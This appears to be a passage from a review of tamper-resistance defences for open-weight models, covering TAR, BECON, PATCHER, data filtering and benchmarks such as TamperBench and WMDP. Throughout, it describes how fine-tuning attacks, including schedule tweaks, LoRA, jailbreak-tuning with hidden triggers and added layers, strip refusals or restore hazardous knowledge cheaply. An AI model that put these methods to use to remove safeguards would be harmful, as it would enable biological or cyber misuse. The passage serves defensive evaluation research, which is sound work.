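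Changing the learning-rate schedule defeated TAR more dependably than repetition did. Qi and colleagues noticed that in the less successful attacks, the loss jumped sharply in the first few steps. They suspect that TAR worked partly by making this early stage of training unstable. With a schedule that avoided the instability, the attack recovered most of the accuracy every time, with no noticeable extra computation. By their rough estimate, such an attack takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. A data-centre processor of the kind they used can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need about 15 minutes at full speed.

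Qi and colleagues also measured how much knowledge prompts alone could elicit from TAR's first released version, which came out before Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the training data. The model's biosecurity accuracy was about 25% in the standard test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues changed the format and read its full answers.

Fine-tuning with LoRA also largely defeated TAR, as Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported. But only two of the 28 attacks in the average that Qi and colleagues examined used LoRA, while 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two restore it to 65%, the average is 27.9%. That makes the defense look successful, but an attacker who picks either of those two attacks gets 65%.

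### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues studied two defences closely. Hossain and colleagues tested many more in TamperBench. For every combination of model and attack, they tried 40 attack settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by whether they comply with a harmful request and how specific and convincing they are.

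The main experiment covered 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences that other researchers had published. Six of the nine attacks used harmful fine-tuning data, two used harmless data, and one altered the model's internal representations while it was running. At least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74. The table ranks the six harmful fine-tuning attacks by average harmfulness across the models.

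| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, hidden trigger | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in other languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, altered style | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning combines harmful examples with tricks people use to get around refusals. The version at the top of the table did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, so a developer who tested only that attack would have missed the worst result for the other seven. But the averages are close, and plain fine-tuning did almost as well as the more elaborate methods once Hossain and colleagues searched for good settings.

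The published defences made little difference. CRL, which trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Under malicious attacks, the CRL model's average was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a less capable model will tend to score lower even if it complies just as often.

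How much TAR seems to help also depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini scored the results above. With a smaller model trained specifically for scoring, TAR's average score over malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. CRL still made little difference, at 0.70.

Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL and RSN-Tune were about as ineffective as SDD, leaving average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.1 without bringing average harmfulness under 0.70.

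These defences were tested with their developers' default settings, which may understate how well they can work, so Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. Booster then lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, no version of either defence brought harmfulness below 0.82. So tuning can produce a defence that stops a careless or heavily constrained attacker, but it didn't help against one who could train freely.

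Choosing the best of 40 runs makes every attack look slightly better than it is, because some runs score well by luck. But the undefended models went through the same search, so comparing them with the defended models is fair. Larger models don't seem to be safer. In a smaller experiment with LoRA, harmfulness reached 0.86 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for a Llama model with 70 billion, both higher than for the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. All of these tests concern refusals, and Hossain and colleagues did not study defences that try to keep knowledge out of a model.

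### What a credible test must include

A credible test has to search over attack settings, as an attacker would. BECON, for example, withstood five passes at one learning rate but largely failed at a higher one. The search should cover different optimizers, learning rates and training lengths, and both full fine-tuning and adapters, with several random seeds for the most promising combinations. The developer should then report the worst result alongside any average. Qi and colleagues add that a developer who can't cover that range should make a narrower claim. They also recommend studying how a defence works to find the attacks most likely to break it, which is how they found the attack that defeated TAR most reliably.

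The test also needs several types of attack. A search over settings for labelled fine-tuning might never have revealed that CUTI-domain fails against unlabelled adaptation, or that five image defences fail against an attacker who has only permitted data. An attacker can also change the network itself, as the limit theorem for curvature-based defences assumes. Other attacks work without changing the weights. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) got round restrictions on image classifiers with such an attack in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*. Kuo and colleagues found that, without any fine-tuning, defended language models can output harmful knowledge they have retained. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues for this reason that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of how well an open-weight model resists tampering.

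To interpret the scores, a developer needs to know what the attacker could have achieved without the released weights. NTLBench includes neither a model trained from scratch on the attacker's tenth of the data nor an unprotected model fine-tuned on it. SOPHON's 72.9% therefore shows that the restriction failed, but not how much the released weights still helped the attacker. Henderson and colleagues could include a from-scratch baseline because their language model was very small. For large models, training from scratch usually costs too much for routine comparisons. The practical baseline is then the undefended model, provided it is subjected to the same attacks and searches. This comparison shows how much the defence adds, but not whether the attacker would do better to train from scratch.

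Finally, the developer should state how large an attack the defence is meant to withstand. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. *TamperTest* offers one way to produce such a rating for language models. It measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, so a buyer or regulator can see when the defence failed.

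Resistance measured in training steps can sound more impressive than it is. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences have lasted only several hundred in tests by other researchers. Even 10,000 steps cost only about $200 in one experiment with a fairly small language model, the essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates. At that rate, a search over 40 runs of 1,000 steps each would cost about $800. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the essay's author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with size. The number of steps a defence withstands on a small model is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to break the same defence on a large one.

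## What permitted users lose

A restriction has drawbacks even if nobody attacks it. The released model may be worse at things it could already do and harder to fine-tune for permitted tasks. The developer also has to pay for extra computation before release.

Researchers need to test how well a protected model performs as released separately from how well it can be adapted to harmless tasks, because a defence can do well on one and badly on the other. T-Vaccine's developers measured ordinary ability by fine-tuning the protected model on harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues, who included T-Vaccine in TamperBench, tested it before any such fine-tuning and found that it had cut the MMLU-Pro scores of 8-billion-parameter Llama models from about 40% to about 8%, no better than guessing among ten answers. The protected model usually copied an example from the prompt, stopped before answering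 or answered wrongly.

### Performance as released

TAR also causes a large loss of general ability. The biosecurity model's MMLU score fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing.

The loss was greater on MMLU-Pro, where the score fell from about 45% to 18%, but part of that drop came from formatting. In 22% of its answers, the TAR model did not give the letter that the question asked for. When Hossain and colleagues had another language model grade the answers by their content, the score rose to 24%. That still leaves a gap of about 20 points, so formatting does not explain most of the loss.

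A large loss doesn't always come from the defence's mechanism. CTRL, which trains on rewritten questions and answers, also lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to about 8%. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 3% after ordinary training on the same mix of datasets without CTRL's rewriting. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the training settings or the data caused the low scores. Better settings can reduce the loss from some defences. When they tuned Booster for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 8 points instead of 14.

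BECON does much less damage. Nguyen and colleagues compared a protected Llama-2-7B with the original, before and after fine-tuning each on three harmless tasks.

| Test | Original | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| As released: MMLU | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| As released: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| As released: ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| As released: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 59.0% | 55.3% |
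| After fine-tuning: SST2 (film reviews) | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| After fine-tuning: AG News (sorting articles by topic) | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| After fine-tuning: GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.2% | 16.0% |

BECON barely changes MMLU scores but lowers scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed those losses. TamperBench can measure many abilities, including instruction following, mathematics, programming and biology research, as well as needless refusals of safe requests, but Hossain and colleagues rely on 560 MMLU-Pro questions for their main results. They found that when tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, four other measures each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This doesn't rule out losses on other measures when the MMLU-Pro score stays steady.

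### Learning permitted tasks

Much of the research on classifiers reports only accuracy on the original data. NTLBench includes fine-tuning on permitted data, but as an attack. Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing whether permitted users can still adapt a model, since they measure how hard it is to train a new head for the permitted task. But that task is ImageNet, which the network had already learned, and their definition of an immunized model permits only the original task. A good result therefore doesn't show that a hospital could adapt the network to a new task such as reading X-rays.

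Language model researchers test new tasks more often. BECON made almost no difference to results on film reviews and improved them on news articles, though each figure comes from a single run. On mathematics, the protected model scored 2.2 points lower than the original, a drop of about 12%.

That loss may come from refusal training, which BECON includes and the original model in the table had not received. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which also used only harmless data, a model with ordinary refusal training scored 12.2% on GSM8K, below BECON's 16.0%. A developer who planned to add refusal training anyway would apparently lose nothing on mathematics by choosing BECON.

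Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned TAR's biosecurity and chemical security models on economics text. The two models started at 59.7% and 58.6% on high-school economics questions, and the researchers conclude that models protected with TAR can still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks. Comparing a protected model before and after training can show that it still learns, but not whether an undefended model would have learned more or faster.

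Wang, Zhu and Wang say in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) that SEAM models remain useful for benign tasks. But SEAM needs a dataset to represent those tasks, and the researchers used only Alpaca's general instructions, leaving the search for the best dataset to future research.

PATCHER's results depend on how the user fine-tunes. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports that a protected model reached 29.6% on GSM8K with full fine-tuning, but only 16.6% or 20.0% with LoRA, depending on the size of LoRA's correction to the weights. A model with ordinary refusal training also reached just 16.0% with LoRA, so PATCHER probably isn't the cause of the low LoRA scores, although the researchers suggest that a model trained to withstand small changes to its weights may not learn well from LoRA's small corrections.

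### Why easy tasks hide a loss

Classifying film reviews is a poor test of how well a model can still be adapted to benign tasks. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of Llama-2-7B, one with ordinary refusal training and five with different defences. On SST2, which tests film-review sentiment, all six scored between 91.7% and 93.6%. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, scores ranged from 9.2% to 16.3%, so the best version scored nearly twice as high as the worst.

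A pre-trained language model can already distinguish praise from criticism. Fine-tuning on the sentiment dataset SST2 probably teaches it little more than to answer with exactly "positive" or "negative", as the scoring requires. A defence could make new skills much harder to learn without preventing this small adjustment.

Long training can also hide a loss. These models made 20 passes through the data, which gives a model that learns more slowly time to catch up. Developers should therefore report accuracy at several points during training as well as at the end.

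### How selective the defences are

A selective defence makes the restricted task much harder to learn while leaving permitted tasks about as easy as before. The fairest comparison gives both tasks the same amount of training. Experiments that mix harmful and permitted data do this automatically, because the model trains on both in a single run.

In every run below, a fifth of the examples were harmful. Each pair of figures gives the result without the defence, then with it. The baseline without the defence is the original chat model for SEAM and ordinary refusal training for the others. Permitted scores measure accuracy for mathematics and news, and instruction following for the rest. The papers use different measures of harmfulness, so the figures are comparable only within a row. A dash means there is no matching pair of figures.

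| Defence | Permitted data | Harmful answers | Permitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | Mathematics | 23.9% → 3.7% | 10.9% → 15.4% |
| BECON | News | 34.6% → 13.6% | 85.4% → 86.8% |
| Condition number, adapted to Llama-2 | Mathematics | 23.9% → 27.8% | 10.9% → 11.5% |
| Condition number, adapted to Llama-2 | News | 34.6% → 38.0% | 85.4% → 84.3% |
| PATCHER | General instructions | 48.8% → 42.8% | 13.3% → 13.7% |
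| PATCHER | Programming | 48.7% → 36.2% | 14.6% → 18.1% |
| TAR | General instructions | 48.8% → 85.2% | 13.3% → 20.7% |
| SEAM | General instructions | 76.6% → 9.5% | – |

In these runs, BECON is clearly selective and PATCHER is modestly so. The adapted condition-number method gives no protection to offset what permitted users lose. The TAR result comes from the PATCHER experiments, which are weak evidence about TAR.

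BECON's selectivity doesn't last against long attacks, but honest users would still have the lower ARC-Easy and HellaSwag scores.

A low harmful score can also mean a model has become worse at learning anything. The PATCHER experiments include LoRA runs on the usual mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems, and also cover Vaccine, an earlier defence that trains a model to tolerate shifts in its internal representations. Each cell gives accuracy on mathematics, then the percentage of harmful answers.

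| Defence | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 16.0 / 1.3 | 9.0 / 67.5 |
| Vaccine | 29.1 / 16.5 | 22.1 / 78.7 |
| Booster | 8.0 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 62.7 |
| PATCHER | 16.6 / 0.7 | 19.1 / 61.0 |

At the lower rate, the Vaccine model learned the most mathematics and the most harmful behaviour, while the Booster model learned the least of both. Someone who looked only at the harmful scores would have picked Booster. At the higher rate, the Booster model learned almost no mathematics, but Booster did little to stop it from learning to give harmful answers. PATCHER did better, with twice the mathematics score of ordinary refusal training and slightly fewer harmful answers.

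Zheng and colleagues' image experiments show the same problem. When they used only the term that raises κ for the harmful task, identifying the country in a photograph, κ for ImageNet rose just as much, with both becoming about 20.7 times larger on ResNet18. SpecDef obstructs all fine-tuning by design.

### Tasks close to the boundary

Vaccine research and pathogen design draw on much of the same biology, so a defence that blocks one may well block the other. The permitted tasks in the tests above are film reviews, news, school mathematics, economics, programming and general instructions, and none is close to a restricted subject. SEAM's test on harmless prompts that sound sensitive is closer, but it used only LoRA. Henderson and colleagues used the same biographies for a permitted and a restricted task, though their model had already been trained on the permitted one.

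Zheng and colleagues' analysis of linear models helps explain why results on distant permitted tasks may not carry over to those near the boundary. In the earlier example, stretching direction A raised κ tenfold for harmful inputs, which vary mostly along A, and lowered it for permitted inputs, which vary mostly along B. Suppose another permitted task lies close to the boundary, and its inputs vary five times as much along A as along B. The same stretch raises its κ from 5 to 50, a tenfold increase like the harmful task's. A developer who tested only the distant task, which became easier, would wrongly conclude that the defence was selective.

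Medical imaging and face analysis should be easier to separate, because X-rays and portraits look very different. Detecting signs of a genetic condition in photographs of faces would be a harder case. A restriction on all face images would prevent a doctor from doing this. SOPHON's label-based loss might allow it, though Deng and colleagues did not test that loss on faces.

Fine-tuning on permitted tasks that resemble restricted ones may also weaken the restriction by accident. With PATCHER, models gave harmful answers about twice as often when the permitted examples were general instructions as when they were mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that general instructions resemble harmful data more closely and so interfere more with the model's safety training. Text about vaccines presumably resembles text about pathogens even more closely.

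A good test would therefore be to fine-tune protected and unprotected models on a neighbouring task, then measure how well they learned it and whether the restriction survived. Tamirisa and colleagues measured both for economics. For biology, developers could use LAB-Bench, which tests research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures. LAB-Bench is already part of TamperBench, though Hossain and colleagues don't use it in their main results.

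### The developer's computing costs

The extra training takes hours on the small models researchers have used, and the developer has to do it only once. The table shows the time and peak memory needed for Llama-2-7B, from Nguyen and colleagues, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from the PATCHER experiments.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | – | 1.0 hours, 35 GB |
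| Condition number, adapted | 1.5 hours, 80 GB | – |
| RepNoise | 2.6 hours, 87 GB | – |
| TAR | 2.7 hours, 78 GB | 2.5 hours, 71 GB |
| BECON | 5.7 hours, 60 GB | – |
| Booster | – | 3.3 hours, 54 GB |
| PATCHER | – | 2.3 hours, 44 GB |
| PATCHER, stages in parallel | – | 1.6 hours, 91 GB |

BECON takes about twice as long as TAR but needs less memory, because it keeps only one copy of the model and doesn't store the internal activations that TAR uses in its loss. SpecDef needs by far the least compute, since it involves no training.

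These times exclude the search for good settings. The PATCHER researchers tried 16 combinations of settings for Booster. If each took the full 3.3 hours, the search took about 53 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary refusal training. Memory can be a harder limit than time. They repeatedly ran out of memory when they tried to train TAR on Llama-3-8B, so they tested the published model instead.

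## Whether the methods extend to hazardous capabilities

A developer who wants an image classifier to fail on USPS digits can collect examples of them, tell them apart from other pictures, pick a permitted task that needs different knowledge, and count the wrong answers. All four steps are harder when the goal is to stop a language model from helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

### Assumptions carried over from classifiers

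Most of the methods need examples of what the developer wants to block. For weapons work, researchers use safer text on related subjects, and even that takes money and expertise to collect. The makers of the WMDP benchmark reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A defence trained on such substitutes has to generalise to more dangerous material that it was not trained on. Examples of hacking are also incomplete. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 264 practice challenges, which covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers were simulating an attacker, but a defender would probably have the same difficulty.

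Restricting a domain also requires deciding what falls inside it. For images, dataset membership can settle this, but no such label separates dangerous biology from ordinary biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither keywords nor coarse removal of internal features can separate them. O'Brien and colleagues say that attempts to draw the line usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. They avoided the problem by using WMDP to define the domain. Refusal training has the same weakness. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, yet it never refused Wallace and colleagues' hacking exercises, presumably because the exercises look like ordinary security training.

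Restrictions work best when the permitted and restricted tasks have little in common. SOPHON held up fairly well when the two tasks had different classes but failed when they had the same classes. Hazardous capabilities share both facts and general skills with permitted ones. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the reasons gpt-oss failed at hacking had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Every developer wants to improve those skills, and improving them will make a model better at hacking even if it learns nothing new about security.

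### What WMDP can and cannot show

Accuracy directly measures how well a classifier assigns the right class, but accuracy on a test such as WMDP measures hazardous capabilities only indirectly. WMDP's biology questions cover six topics, including dual-use virology, viral vectors and the genetic engineering of viruses. Experts wrote them to test knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

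Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A score of 45% may therefore come from some knowledge of the biology or from patterns in how people write multiple-choice questions. The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps the 868 questions that three other language models couldn't answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and makes the model judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

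WMDP is most useful for comparing models under the same attack. If a protected model regains its score about as fast as an unprotected one improves, the protection did little, even if the test is crude. A low score is weaker evidence that the protection worked, because the model may retain the knowledge but fail at the answer format, as TAR's first released version did.

No score on WMDP shows whether a model could plan an experiment or work out why one failed. Wallace and colleagues used tests that come closer. For one of them, biologists with PhDs wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves and hadn't published, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was very good at written questions about biological threats but worse than the experts at finding errors in procedures. A test of facts alone would have missed that difference. (These are results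 from 2025, and newer models may have closed the gap.)

### Relearning on WMDP biology

Rosati and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of how quickly fine-tuning restores WMDP biology scores. They included TAR, RepNoise and several unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model.

RepNoise makes a model's features for harmful text resemble noise, which is meant to leave fine-tuning with little to build on. RMU, a widely used unlearning method, is similar but pushes the features towards a fixed random vector and holds the features for permitted text in place. ELM trains the model to treat a restricted subject as someone unfamiliar with it would. NPO-SAM lowers the probability of restricted text and is designed to keep it low after small changes to the weights, in order to resist relearning.

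The table gives the average number of steps needed to pass 60% accuracy at five learning rates. "Not reached" means the average score was still below 60% after 510 steps, which seems to have been the limit.

| Model | Accuracy before | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprotected | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
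| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | Not reached | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Data filtering (different base model) | 40.8% | – | – | – | Not reached | 126 |

Most of the defences look effective at the lowest learning rate, but an attacker can choose a different one. At the most effective rate for attacking each model, the nine methods applied after pre-training raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 10 to between 20 and 66. TAR did best by this measure. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps cost $200, so 66 steps would cost about $1.30.

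The unprotected model started at 48.2%, barely above the longest-answer rule's score. It also had to improve to pass 60%, so the attack did more than restore what the defences had suppressed. Some of the early gain in every row may come from learning how to take the test.

Rosati and colleagues also added SpecDef to the ELM model, and with a large enough multiplier every run diverged within about ten steps. As their limit theorem predicts, an attacker could undo this by adding layers. In a test with one protected layer, adding one to three layers brought the model back above 60% in 30 to 130 steps.

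### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues took a different approach, shown in the table's last row. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model would never learn it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised material.

Their filter first flagged any training document containing at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents in WMDP's biology collection. A small classifier then decided whether to remove each flagged document. More than 90% of the documents never reached the classifier, so running it added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of those used in pre-training.

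The filtered models scored at about chance on the questions without visible options, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the WMDP documents. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

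Rosati and colleagues, by contrast, got a filtered model past 60% in 126 steps. The learning rates don't explain the difference, since O'Brien and colleagues used 0.00002, which lies between the two rates that Rosati and colleagues tried on this model. The test itself probably explains more of it. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it passed 50% on WMDP biology. Rosati and colleagues' filtered model therefore quickly beat a score that its unfiltered counterpart had barely approached after 550 billion tokens. That seems too fast for the model to have learned so much biology, so it probably learned partly how to answer the test's questions.

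For the same reason, the last row can't be compared directly with the others. The filtered model has a weaker base than Llama-3.1-8B, and the table doesn't include an unfiltered version of it as a baseline.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked once the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues remark that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. Their point is fair for looking up a single fact, but less so for combining many sources, and web browsing noticeably improved gpt-oss's biology results in OpenAI's tests.

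Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data without making models reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If they are right, hacking will be difficult to filter out, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming.

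### Follow-up studies of filtering

In later work, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a page. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as the restricted domain and biology as the neighbouring permitted one.

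They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text. For the largest model, token filtering was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology and had no effect on more distant subjects. Undoing it took 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, took 1.5 times as many.

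In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. Every 50 steps of pre-training, they took one step that increased the model's error on some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on to bring its error on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. For a model with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression. Suppression multiplied the number of tokens needed by 3 for their smallest model and by 20 for their largest, and the factor grew with model size.

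Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pre-training data. But matching the error on medical papers is easier than relearning medicine, since a model can lower its error partly by learning the papers' style. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one when the attack ended. Suppression also made the model worse at biology, though most of that loss came from the filtering applied to both models.

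Protein data is unusually well suited to filtering because databases record which organism each sequence comes from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of proteins, excluding viral proteins from the training data. Filtering made the largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but left it about as good on all other proteins.

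Most of the average loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the model lost almost nothing on the family that includes influenza. The restriction was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the largest model's performance for less than $80, using at most 0.4% as many tokens as pre-training. Even though the restricted domain was sharply defined, fine-tuning on permitted data also restored much of the ability. Laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins were enough to close 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model in predicting mutations.

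Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. In their own experiments, the cost rose with model size, and they think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. It is unclear how quickly the cost would rise, because larger protein models needed a larger share of their pre-training tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share.

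Other researchers let the model learn the hazardous material but confine what it learns to parts they can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some parameters for the restricted subject and later erases them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. The method directs hazardous text to particular sub-networks and removes them from the public version, while authorized users get the complete model. This would suit a developer who wants to serve vetted biologists as well as the public. But anyone can still fine-tune the public version, so the main test is still whether fine-tuning restores the hazardous knowledge.

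### How developers handle the risk

Developers filter hazardous text but have published little about how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, are better documented. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before release whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, OpenAI uses the "High" label for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

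Wallace and colleagues answered the first question by attacking the model themselves. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. They then used it to train one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking, with access to a command line.

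The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on all but one of the company's internal biology tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below High. The hacking version barely improved. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. On the second question, other open models already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests without being fine-tuned for the purpose.

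OpenAI therefore justified the release by the model's limited ability, and did not argue that the model would resist fine-tuning. That reasoning was sound for gpt-oss in 2025, but it doesn't apply to a model that reaches the threshold after an attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with other open models. A series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly better than the last.

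The study also gives some evidence that mild filtering has little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training. Wallace and colleagues saw no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models differ in other ways too, but it seems that a developer who wants a model to lack knowledge of a subject has to remove nearly all the text about it.

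Developers of biological models have mostly relied on leaving data out of training. Evo 2, a genome model described in *Nature* in 2026, was trained without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities. Tse and colleagues consider the difficulty of fine-tuning the largest language models a barrier in itself.

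Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued. They thought developers would need new approaches, including ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, and cited TAR and Henderson and colleagues' work as examples of these.

### What partial protection is worth

None of these methods stops a determined attacker, so the practical question is whether an obstacle that someone can overcome is still worth having.

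The best argument for restricting adaptation is that many people who might misuse a model can't fine-tune one, or would give up if the first attempt failed. Requiring more fine-tuning steps probably deters few of those who can. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data will be the bigger obstacle, since collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This favours data filtering over methods such as RepNoise, which a few dozen steps can undo. The need for data is not much of an obstacle with proteins, where most of the relevant data is already public.

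Defences can also prevent accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning, and filtering did well at this. Honest users have no reason to search for the most harmful learning rate, so a defence can be useful to them even if an expert could break it in an afternoon.

The first argument against partial protection is that one successful attacker can publish the unlocked model. "Uncensored" versions of many open models, which no longer refuse requests, are already easy to find. Models with restored knowledge of pathogens may spread less readily, because fewer people want them and a group planning an attack has good reason to stay quiet. But Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous skills can be a by-product of training for ordinary science. A laboratory might restore a model's knowledge of virology for honest research and publish the model, and the original developer could do nothing about it.

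Unprotected models limit the benefit further, because a restriction helps only with abilities that no unprotected model has. Restricting gpt-oss would therefore have had very little benefit. If a model is well ahead of its rivals, a restriction could matter until an unprotected model catches up.

The developer also can't recall the weights, so the restriction has to withstand every attack invented later, and attacks will probably get cheaper. A defence that costs $10,000 to break today shouldn't count as a $10,000 barrier for the life of the model.

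On balance, partial protection is worth adding when it is cheap and does little harm to permitted users. Filtering comes closest, at least for factual knowledge and for developers who are training a new model anyway. TAR is harder to justify, because it removes much of the model's general knowledge but delays relearning by only a few dozen steps. In either case, the developer should first test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If that version would be too dangerous to release, a safeguard that someone can remove for $100 does not justify releasing the protected one.
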